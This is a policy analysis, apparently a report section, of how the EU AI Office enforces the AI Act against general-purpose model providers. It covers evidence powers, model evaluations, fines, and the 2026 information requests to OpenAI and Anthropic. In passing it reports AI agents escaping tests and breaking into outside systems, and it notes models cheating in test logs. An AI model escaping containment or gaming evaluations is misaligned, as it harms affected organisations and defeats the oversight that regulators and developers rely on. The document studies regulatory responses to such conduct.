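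Requiring a full report on each of these would be a mistake. At one hour per report, 20,000 reports would occupy all 145 of the AI Office's staff for more than three weeks, and the serious cases could easily get lost among the trivial ones.

The legal dispute may also have affected what the companies sent. Constantin relays Euronews' account that both had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. A company may feel free to choose what to include if it thinks it is volunteering information rather than meeting a duty under Article 55 to report the relevant facts. Virkkunen's statement that the companies did report doesn't settle whether they thought they were required to.

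The United States has addressed incidents during training and testing more directly, but only through voluntary guidance. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten practices for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) says they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A company following them wouldn't first have to decide whether its model was on the market.

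The AI Office could get much of the missing information without thousands of full reports by asking signatories for a monthly count of escapes and near misses, with the model involved, whether it was on the market, and whether anyone in the EU was affected. This is feasible since signatories already have to consider near misses in their risk assessments. If a company couldn't provide this information, that would show it doesn't know what its agents are doing.

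## What evidence can the AI Office demand?

The AI Office can demand documents and answers from any provider of a general-purpose model, and in two situations it can test the model itself.

| Evidence | Basis | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | All providers, except those of some open-source models | When the AI Office asks |
| Framework and Model Reports | The Code | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Unasked, on the Code's deadlines |
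| Other documents and answers | Article 91 | Any provider | By the deadline in the request |
| Access to the model | Article 92 | The provider of the model under evaluation | By the deadline in the Commission's decision |

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the technical documentation to cover how the company trained and tested the model and what its evaluation found. National authorities can also ask for this documentation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* sets out the minimum contents "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a company with a systemic-risk model should write much more than a start-up with a small one.

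Meta hasn't signed the Code, so it doesn't have to provide a Model Report. Apart from notifications and incident reports, the AI Office may learn little about Meta's evaluations until it asks. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

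### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. That seems broad enough to cover raw test results or internal messages about whether to release a model. According to Mondaq, a valid request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August 2026.

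A provider of a general-purpose model has to answer. There is some room for confusion here, because the July 2026 amendments created a "simple request" that a company may ignore, although any answer it does give must be correct. The amended text from Osborne Clarke puts simple requests in Article 75a, which applies to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the model behind it. There is no voluntary version for models. A provider that ignores an Article 91 request risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches its main duties, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover, which isn't in that article.)

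According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office has described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, and said they may intensify now that it has formal powers. Talking is quicker than exchanging formal requests, and engineers may explain a test better in a meeting than in a letter edited by lawyers. But it's unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for a misleading answer in such a meeting, because Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same point as formal requests. If a decision depends on a particular fact, the Office should ask for it again in writing under Article 91.

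### When the AI Office can test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation on either of two grounds, after the AI Office has consulted the board of member states.

One ground is to check whether a provider is complying with the Act. It applies to any general-purpose model, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so the Office has to ask for documents first.

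The other is to investigate systemic risks at Union level. This applies only to systemic-risk models, but it requires neither an earlier request for documents nor suspicion that the company has broken the law. Christoph describes a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel as the trigger, but the Article's wording is "in particular" following an alert, so the Office can also act without one.

The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for its request for access, along with the deadline and the possible fines. Before requesting access, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

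Article 92 mentions access through APIs (interfaces that let one program send requests to another) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Through an ordinary API, a tester can ask the model questions and read the answers. That is enough to find many dangerous abilities, but not to tell why the model refused a request, whether a filter blocked a response, or how the model would behave after retraining. With the source code, a tester can check how the company's software runs the model, but the code doesn't contain the parameters the model learned in training.

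### What the implementing regulation adds

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the details and, unlike the Code, is binding. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can request the model's parameters, internal access, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access can include every level that the provider gives its own employees, so if the company's testers have a version of the model without safeguards, the Commission should be able to ask for it. Article 92 of the Act allows access through "further appropriate technical means", which is open-ended wording. A company's objection that Article 92 never mentions parameters, and that an implementing regulation can't extend the Act, therefore looks weak.

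The Commission can also set minimum speeds. Otherwise, a company could frustrate an evaluation without refusing anything. For example, 10,000 one-hour test runs would take about six weeks if the company allowed only ten at a time, but just over two days if it allowed 200.

The provider may have to turn off any logging of the Commission's use of the model. Under the Code, signatories similarly may not store an outside evaluator's test runs without permission.

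The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them from the Scientific Panel, from a standing list drawn up after a public call, or through ordinary procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically rule the expert out. The company can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't qualify. This avoids a problem with the Code, under which the company being examined chooses its own evaluators.

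The implementing regulation contains nothing on interviewing staff. The Commission can send the company written questions and hold a structured dialogue with it, but the company decides who speaks. The rules for models also do not provide for inspections of the company's offices.

The AI Office has stronger powers over some products than over models. If one company makes both the model and the product, Article 75a usually lets the Office inspect premises, order the company to keep documents, and interview people during an inspection. The Office could therefore question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT as a product more easily than about the evaluation of its underlying model.

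An inspection of ChatGPT might still turn up evidence about the model. Under Article 75a, the Office may use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation". The duties on models are part of the same Regulation, so the Office could probably use the evidence in a case about the model. But it must tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection, so OpenAI would have good reason to complain if inspectors who came about ChatGPT's transparency notices questioned engineers about biological weapons.

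This gap matters because documents rarely record everything. In the Corvane example, the decision depended on whether vetting would cut the success rate of attacks to 5.5% or only to 7%. The AI Office might learn more by talking to the person who chose 5.5% than by reading the report that contains the figure.

### What protects the provider

Article 78 limits the Commission to requesting data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising its powers, and the access it requests must suit the objectives of the evaluation. If the Commission only wants to know whether the public version of a model follows dangerous instructions, it would struggle to justify asking for the model's parameters.

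Article 78 also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, secure the data it gets, and delete that data when the Commission no longer needs it. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have a confidentiality arrangement with it.

None of this entitles a company to withhold a trade secret from the AI Office. Article 53 also requires companies to give information to firms that build on their models, and it expressly preserves trade secret protection for that information. It has no such provision for documents that go to the AI Office. Instead, it requires the authorities to treat trade secrets confidentially, which implies that they will receive them.

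Secrecy is more contentious when the Commission wants to show one company's documents to another, such as when it compares two providers' tests in a case against one of them. It then has to weigh the accused company's need to see the evidence against the harm to the company that supplied it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar test from a 2024 competition case in Germany's Federal Supreme Court, where disclosure had to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". That ruling doesn't bind the Commission, but companies that want to limit disclosure are likely to argue for the same test.

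Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers, but they can't show it to the company. This is awkward in a dispute about test results, because the company's own engineers know the model best.

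The Commission has five years from the conduct, or from when it ended, to impose a fine. A request for documents or for access to a model restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, said in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the draft regulation needed "significant improvements". The final version does require a lot from providers, but the regulator would find it hard to check the work of a company's own testers if it had less access than they do.

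### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office also gets evidence from companies that build on someone else's model. Under Article 89(2), such a company can lodge a complaint alleging that the model's provider has broken the Act. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can lead to an Article 91 request. If the Commission opens proceedings after a complaint and then finds no grounds for a fine, it must let the complainant give its views before adopting a decision to close the proceedings.

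A recruitment firm that builds on a model will notice if the provider's documentation is missing or wrong, or if the model starts behaving strangely. But the firm will rarely know how the provider tested for weapons risks, and it may be reluctant to accuse a supplier it can't easily replace.

A model provider's employees know more than the AI Office does. In November 2025 the Office opened an online whistleblower tool that lets people who work with a provider report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. It is doubtful how much the directive helps an engineer in San Francisco with an American contract.

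Trade secrecy is less of an obstacle than an employee might fear. Article 78 makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing misconduct to protect the public interest. Margoni and King (2026) also read Article 78 as subject to the directive's limits on secrecy.

The rules on access to the file pose a bigger danger to whistleblowers. Under the implementing regulation, people who voluntarily give the Commission documents for its proceedings agree that it may grant access to them. The accused company's outside lawyers might then read an internal memo that only six people received, and its contents could identify the source even without a name. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if the harm to the person who supplied it would outweigh the company's need to see it. The Commission should treat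 whistleblowers' documents as such a case. It would be safer to use the tip to write a precise Article 91 request, so that the company itself has to produce the memo.

### What counts as proof?

The strength of evidence the Commission needs depends on what it wants to do. To order urgent interim measures, it must establish a risk of serious damage and make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the case looks sound at first sight. To fine a company, it must find that the company broke its duties intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

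The Commission can show that a company breached its duty to evaluate a model without proving that the model is dangerous. If Corvane had tested for biological weapons risk with the model's filters switched on and no biologist on the team, the Commission could argue that the evaluation was inadequate without knowing what the model can do. It needs much more evidence to show that a company failed to reduce a risk, because it then has to prove something about the risk itself.

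Suppose Corvane writes in its Model Report that its model "gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon". The AI Office could look at four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | How well the model answers a fixed set of questions about dangerous biology | Whether the answers help someone in a laboratory |
| Reasoned safety argument | Which assumptions the claim depends on | Whether the assumptions are true |
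| Raw test logs | What the model did in each run, including refusals, software errors and cheating | What happened in tests the company didn't run or didn't hand over |
| Independent rerun | Whether someone else gets the same result | Whether the test measured the right thing |

A benchmark score is easy to misread without the right comparison. If the model scores 30% on hard questions about viruses and specialists average 40%, Corvane may present that as reassuring. But a novice with a search engine might score only 10%, and the claim is mainly about what such a person could do with the model's help. A low score is strong evidence only if an attacker needs the skill the benchmark measures and the testers tried hard to draw it out of the model. A high score isn't conclusive either, since someone can know all the answers and still fail in the laboratory.

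Corvane's safety argument might therefore rely on an uplift study. Say that 40 novices try a harmless but similar laboratory task with the model and 40 try it without. Six succeed with the model and four without, a difference of 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly:

(0.15 − 0.10) ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 40 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 40) = −0.09 to 0.19

Corvane could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant effect. Yet the result is compatible with the model almost tripling a novice's chance of success, from 10% to 29%. To narrow the interval to 5 percentage points either way, Corvane would need more than 330 people in each group. A regulator should ask whether the evidence supports the claim that the model doesn't help novices, or only the claim that Corvane didn't detect any help.

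An argument with several steps can also be weaker than any of its steps. If the conclusion needs five independent assumptions to hold, and each is 95% likely, the chance that they all hold is only 77%. If the argument instead relies on separate safeguards, any one of which would stop an attacker, each extra safeguard makes it stronger. Corvane should therefore say which kind of argument it is making.

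Raw logs let the AI Office rescore the test under different rules. The Office could find, for example, that half the failures were refusals, or that the model ran out of time just before finishing. But logs of a serious biological test may contain instructions that no one should spread, so the Office needs secure storage and staff who can understand the logs.

Article 92 is more useful for running a different test, with questions the company has never seen, than for rerunning the company's own test exactly, which would repeat its mistakes. If Corvane forgot to give the model access to scientific papers, an independent team with the same setup will get the same low score.

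The best way to check Corvane's claim is probably to use the safety argument to find the assumption that matters most, then have people Corvane didn't choose run a new test of it. The logs would help explain any difference between the new result and Corvane's. A benchmark score alone shouldn't count as enough evidence.

### Can the Office check what companies tell it?

For now, companies write most of what the AI Office reads. They choose the tests and the tiers, decide which results matter, and describe the outcome. Martino Lena argues that access alone won't fix this, because the Office would still judge companies largely by their own idea of what "safe" means and when to stop testing. In one of her examples, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK's AI Security Institute access beforehand, and a few days later committed to hosting outside evaluators. She accepts that Anthropic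 may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that regulators are depending on that good faith.

Her proposed public list of judgement calls would follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. She wants the next revision of the Code to require companies to use the list, and says the Office could write a first version of the list now from public documents.

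The list would show a company's choices but not whether the facts behind them are true. A company could explain why it counts refusals as successes and still report the wrong number of refusals. The Office therefore also needs ways to check the facts.

Training compute is the easiest evidence for the AI Office to start with. Article 53 already lets the Commission set measurement methods so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". A company can estimate training compute from the size of its model and data, or from the hardware it used, and the Office could ask for both figures. If a company reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the systemic-risk threshold, training should have taken about 5.1 million chip-hours at the speed in the Commission's example. If the data centre's records show 8 million, the company has to explain the difference. The extra hours might have an innocent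 explanation, such as failed experiments, which don't count towards the threshold.

A more demanding check would require the company to save copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training. An inspector could rerun a short stretch of training from one copy and see whether it produces the next. This evidence would be much harder to fake than a spreadsheet, but it would also give inspectors some of the company's most valuable secrets.

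To verify test results, the AI Office could check a random sample of logs against the reported scores. If 20 of 1,000 logs don't match and the Office examines 100, it has about an 88% chance of finding at least one mismatch. This check can't find a bad result that the company left out altogether. Companies could register their planned tests with the Office before running them, so that the Office could see if a result was missing.

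Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. Such a team could see how staff reach decisions, which document requests and model tests would not show. Yet the AI Office may not have enough staff. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission has also sought outside technical help, including through a contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. Until the AI Office has more experts, it would do better to check a few important claims properly than to collect longer reports from every company.

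## How are the duties enforced, and what has happened since August 2026?

The AI Office can use documents and tests to find that a provider has broken its duties, but the Commission still has to make the provider address the breach. Under Article 88, which the Future of Life Institute's *Supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring* reproduces, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office.

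A national authority therefore can't fine OpenAI for a poor evaluation. It can ask the Commission to act if it needs help with its own work, such as investigating a hiring tool that runs on OpenAI's model. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests that members of the public could also use this route, since anyone may complain to a national authority about a suspected breach and the authority must take the complaint into account. Nobody has tested that reading, and the right to complain may cover only products that the authority itself supervises.

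As far as is publicly known, between 2 August and early December 2026 the Commission used only the mildest of its formal powers over model providers, which is to request information.

### The steps from dialogue to fine

| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | None of its own | A provider willing to talk |
| Request for information | Article 91 | A stated purpose and legal basis |
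| Evaluation of the model | Article 92 | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Article 93(1)(a) | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Measures to reduce a systemic risk | Article 93(1)(b) | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93(1)(c) | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" |
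| Fine | Article 101 | An intentional or negligent breach, preliminary findings and a hearing |

The AI Office held informal dialogues for a year before it got its formal powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, calls supervision in that period "very cooperative". His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw it from their side.

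The Act separately provides for a "structured dialogue", which the AI Office can start before it requests information, access or measures. Unlike an informal chat, this has legal consequences. An invitation to one restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk during the dialogue before a request for measures, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where a company can settle an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the rules. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments, if its decision relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

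The Commission doesn't have to go through the steps in order. artificialintelligenceact.eu describes Article 101 as a free-standing power to impose fines, so the Commission could fine a company without first asking it to change anything. It can also investigate and request measures before it starts proceedings to fine a company.

The strongest measures work better on models that run on the provider's own servers, because the provider can withdraw these by switching off access in the EU. A recall would achieve very little once thousands of people have downloaded a model's parameters, because the provider cannot delete their copies.

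Providers have procedural rights at each stage. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that these rights come from Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. An authority that imposes a measure must give its reasons and tell the provider how to appeal. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment beforehand, but in an emergency it can hear the provider afterwards.

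In its implementing regulation, the European Commission also gave itself the power to order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions this power. Article 101 lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings, and a company could reasonably argue that blocking a launch is more than a detailed arrangement. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. It would be better to settle this before an emergency.

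A company can challenge any of these decisions in court. The court can change the amount of a fine, but it can only annul a withdrawal or recall if it is unlawful. The decision normally stays in force during the case, so a company that wants to keep its model on sale in the meantime must separately persuade the court to suspend the decision.

### What the Commission can't order

Paragraph 1(a) of the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask providers to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright, cooperation with the authorities and representatives in the EU. It does not cover Article 55, which contains all four duties on systemic-risk models. Christoph and artificialintelligenceact.eu both describe this power too broadly, as one to make providers comply with their obligations in general.

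Take the earlier case in which Corvane tested for biological weapons risk with the filters on and no biologist on the team. The obvious remedy is an order to test the model again properly. Paragraph 1(a) doesn't give the Commission that power, and each of its alternatives has a drawback:

- It can fine Corvane for breaching Article 55, because Article 101 covers all "relevant provisions" of the Act. But a fine punishes the bad test and doesn't produce a good one.
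- It can evaluate the model itself and, if the results are worrying enough, request safeguards. If the model turns out to be harmless, Corvane's testing is still poor, and the next model may not be harmless.
- It can make Corvane correct its technical documentation, which must cover evaluations and falls under Article 53. Corvane could comply by describing its bad test accurately.
- It can restrict the model until Corvane has tested it properly. Article 93 sets fewer written conditions for this than for requesting safeguards, but a court might find it disproportionate if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

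Binding commitments don't clearly solve the problem either, because they must be commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and a promise to repeat a test doesn't reduce risk by itself.

In practice, a letter threatening Corvane with a fine unless it retests the model would probably be enough. The gap matters more with a company that is prepared to go to court. Lawmakers may have set the condition for requesting safeguards because they wanted the Commission to examine a model itself before telling a company how to make it safer, but that doesn't explain why the Commission can't demand a proper evaluation. Adding "55" to the list in paragraph 1(a) would fix this, but the July 2026 amendments did not change the wording.

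### How large can a fine be?

The maximum fine is whichever of these is larger:

3% × worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

Below €500 million in turnover, the fixed amount applies. A company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of it, while a company above €500 million can be fined no more than 3%. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. He also notes that the 3% limit is lower than those in the EU's Digital Services Act (6%) and data protection law (4%).

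The maximum fine depends on turnover in "the preceding financial year". If this means the year before the decision, as it usually does in EU competition cases, the maximum would quadruple for an AI company whose turnover grew from €5 billion to €20 billion during an investigation.

These are ceilings, and an actual fine could be far smaller. Article 101 requires the European Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, keep the fine proportionate, and take into account commitments the company has made, including under the Code.

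The Commission can fine a company up to the same maximum for refusing it information or access to a model, or for giving it misleading answers, even if the company has met its duties under Article 55. The company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the European Commission's *Article 91* makes the company fully responsible for their mistakes.

A company that expects an evaluation to expose a serious breach might still prefer to refuse access and pay the fine for refusing, since the Commission would then lack the evidence for a second fine. A penalty that grew with each day of delay would remove this incentive. The term "periodic penalty payment" appears in Article 101's rule on setting the amount, but the article doesn't state when the Commission may impose one or how large it can be. The Commission would probably have to threaten to restrict the model instead.

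### The first requests for information

The Commission began using its new powers in late August, when it sent information requests to AI companies, but sources disagree about the day. Mätzler gives 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the requests on 26 August, citing a Commission spokesman. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the requests must have been sent earlier if the press had the story on 26 August. Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend, so 29 August, a Saturday, is probably the date of her announcement.

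More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak. The Commission didn't name them. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman told reporters on 1 September that the requests covered the safety and security of models as well as copyright.

Mondaq describes two separate sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. By this account, the Commission asked most of the 30 about copyright, and the number it asked about systemic risk could be quite small. Mätzler instead describes one request common to all recipients, with additional questions on Article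 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Both accounts suggest that the Commission asked only a minority of the recipients about evaluations.

Mätzler also reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title was an unfortunate choice because the Act uses that term for voluntary requests, which it allows for certain AI systems but not for models. A careful lawyer would have seen from the legal basis in the letter that this was not a voluntary request, but a company that had answered badly could at least claim that the title was confusing.

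The August questions were about general practices. Virkkunen told ECO that they covered companies' use of external experts to test their models, which she called an obligation under the AI Act. Because Article 55 doesn't mention external testing, the obligation she described would be hard to enforce against a company that hasn't signed the Code.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

According to Boursorama, the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic by the start of September over break-ins by their models, but it gave no details. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission was demanding information from both companies. Until then, the Commission had not named any recipient of an information request.

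Accounts of what the Commission sent, and when, don't fully match. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission asked both companies in October whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. But Virkkunen said in Lisbon on 9 November that the AI Office had sent specific questions on 6 November about the incidents. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports two requests to each company in total.

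If KultureGeek is right, the two formal requests were probably those of August and November, and the October contact was either informal or a late confirmation that both companies had received the August request. But there may have been three requests. The difference could matter in a dispute over whether a company answered in full, because the duty to answer under Article 91 applies only to formal requests.

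The November questions are clearer. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which of them took place in Europe and which models were involved. Uuk, citing the news service Rapporteur, adds that it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their safety and security practices afterwards. That last question is the most useful for enforcement, because a company might plausibly say it couldn't have foreseen the first escape, but it will find it much harder to explain why it changed nothing.

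According to KultureGeek, both companies' replies arrived on 24 November. No other source seems to give that date, though a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that both had replied.

### The proceedings that may follow

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

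The two statements are compatible, because a regulator can plan a case while reading the answers. The word "only" suggests that the Commission had not yet demanded access to either company's models. KultureGeek reported the same day that the Commission had imposed no penalty.

Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, not that either company had broken the law. The Commission would next send the company preliminary findings. After hearing the company, it could impose a fine, accept commitments or close the case. The implementing regulation sets no deadline for finishing the proceedings.

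Any such case would centre on the dispute over whether the Act covers testing inside a laboratory, but the dates could be just as important. The break-ins that the two companies disclosed in July took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained its power to impose fines. The duties already applied by then, and the five-year limit on fines doesn't exclude their first year. But the companies would argue that nobody should face a penalty that wasn't in force when they acted, and EU courts take that principle seriously.

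The Commission could reduce this problem by focusing on conduct that continued after 2 August. If a company's risk assessment didn't consider that its agents might escape from a test, and the company still hadn't corrected the assessment by the autumn, the breach arguably continued. A case about incomplete answers to the November questions would avoid the problem altogether.

### How many people does the AI Office have?

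News reports give several staff numbers, which count different things. The clearest come from Virkkunen's June reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The AI Office then had more than 140 staff, more than 40 of whom worked in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

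In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. A few days later, AP reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office, who would start monitoring AI companies.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 140 | The whole AI Office, June 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Over 40 | Its AI safety unit, June 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
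| 36 | The evaluation unit, July 2026 | Stan |
| 38 | Additional staff, announced in July 2026 | AP |
| 160 | Minimum that Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | Christoph |

The 36 and the 40 may well be roughly the same people, counted at different times or by different criteria, so adding the two figures would be a mistake. It's also unclear how many of the 38 new staff had started by August, or how many will work on systemic risk.

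Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 78 people, half the number the advocacy group Pour Demain recommends. However, Pour Demain's figure covers all supervision of general-purpose models, including copyright.

Whether 36 people are enough depends on what the Commission wants them to do. Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI involves six people for four months. If the AI Office ran evaluations on that scale, 36 people could handle six at a time, or 18 a year, enough for at least one for each of the 5 to 15 companies that the Code's drafters expected to have systemic-risk models. But nobody would be left to read Model Reports, follow up incidents or check the answers from more than 30 companies.

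Besides the Scientific Panel and any outside experts the Commission appoints, the AI Office has help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department the Office belongs to. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. With this help, the AI Office could probably run one or two serious investigations well, but it couldn't investigate every provider at once.

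### Pressure from Washington and from campaigners

The companies most likely to face a fine are American. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, and Bloomberg reported that the planned proceedings could increase tension between the EU and the US. AP noted in July that recent large antitrust fines on American technology companies had already irritated Trump. The EU also depends heavily on American software, which gives the US government several ways to retaliate.

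Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. According to the report, the EU hoped this would make a global agreement on AI more likely. Virkkunen pointed out in Lisbon that several US states were investigating the incidents. These investigations make it harder to portray a European case as an attack on American companies, though Trump could still do so.

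The campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of government meet, calling for the Commission to go further. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with every measure the law allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies claim about their computing power and test results.

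The letter's second request is more practical, because the Commission can open proceedings in a day but needs people who can read test logs to win them. Pour Demain has campaigned for a larger AI Office, so it isn't neutral on how many staff the Office needs, but the arithmetic above supports its view here.

The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have also called for firm enforcement, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but it says it is hard to predict what the AI Office will do.

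### Should the Commission cooperate first or punish early?

The first argument for cooperation is that companies understand their models far better than the AI Office does. Much of what the Office has learned came from conversations in which companies had little to fear. OpenAI and Anthropic both told it about their incidents before those became public. If the Office then fines them, other companies may disclose only what the law requires, after a lawyer has edited it. The second argument is that the science of evaluation is immature, so a court could overturn an early fine for a "bad" test, which would weaken every later case.

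The Commission's choice of whom to pursue first also raises a question of fairness. It has told providers that its formal powers are for cases where dialogue isn't enough. It has also promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code and to show them greater trust, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Borak lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. If the Commission's first case targets OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the Code, but not Meta, which didn't, other companies could conclude that signing brings more scrutiny and little protection.

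Supporters of early sanctions can point to the limits of cooperation so far. After more than a year of dialogue, Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked a full picture of the incidents and had learned of some from the press. More than 30 companies hadn't joined the dialogues. Dialogue also doesn't change the competitive incentive to release products without enough testing. In her October interview with journalists, cash.ch reports, Virkkunen saw a clear danger that competition would lead companies to do this.

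Christoph makes a related argument about credibility, based on the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that act's main duties taking effect, then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. He wrote this in May 2026, before the AI Office had any such powers. The comparison supports opening proceedings early more than it supports fining early, and Christoph concedes that the team behind those cases was larger and more experienced than the AI Office's.

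Fines may also deter less than either side assumes. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover that sees a 10% chance of receiving the maximum fine, the expected fine is €60 million, or about 26 hours of revenue. If careful testing would delay a major release by several weeks, the expected fine alone is a weak reason to wait.

Losing access to the EU market would cost that company more than a fine. If a fifth of its sales, or €4 billion a year, come from the EU, the maximum fine of €600 million equals about 55 days of EU sales, and it would lose more from a longer suspension of its models. A suspension would also hurt users and businesses in Europe, so the Commission is unlikely to suspend a popular model without strong evidence of danger.

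On balance, the Commission has good reason to move beyond letters now, but not yet to impose large fines for poor evaluations. Opening proceedings would show that its requests were serious, and an Article 92 evaluation would give it evidence that doesn't come from the companies. It also needs to hold Meta to the same standard as the signatories. If any company has given it false or incomplete answers, that would be the best basis for a first fine. The breach would have happened after 2 August, the Commission could prove it from documents, and no judge would have to decide what a good model evaluation looks like.

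## Have the rules changed what AI companies do?

Showing that the AI Act changed a company's behaviour requires knowing what the company did before, what it does now, and why it changed. Published safety policies partly document past and current practices, but companies rarely explain why they changed them.

On the public evidence, the Act and other new laws have led AI companies to produce more documents. Over the same period, most changes to companies' existing safety commitments have weakened them. Outsiders can't tell whether the testing itself has improved.

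### What companies did before the Code

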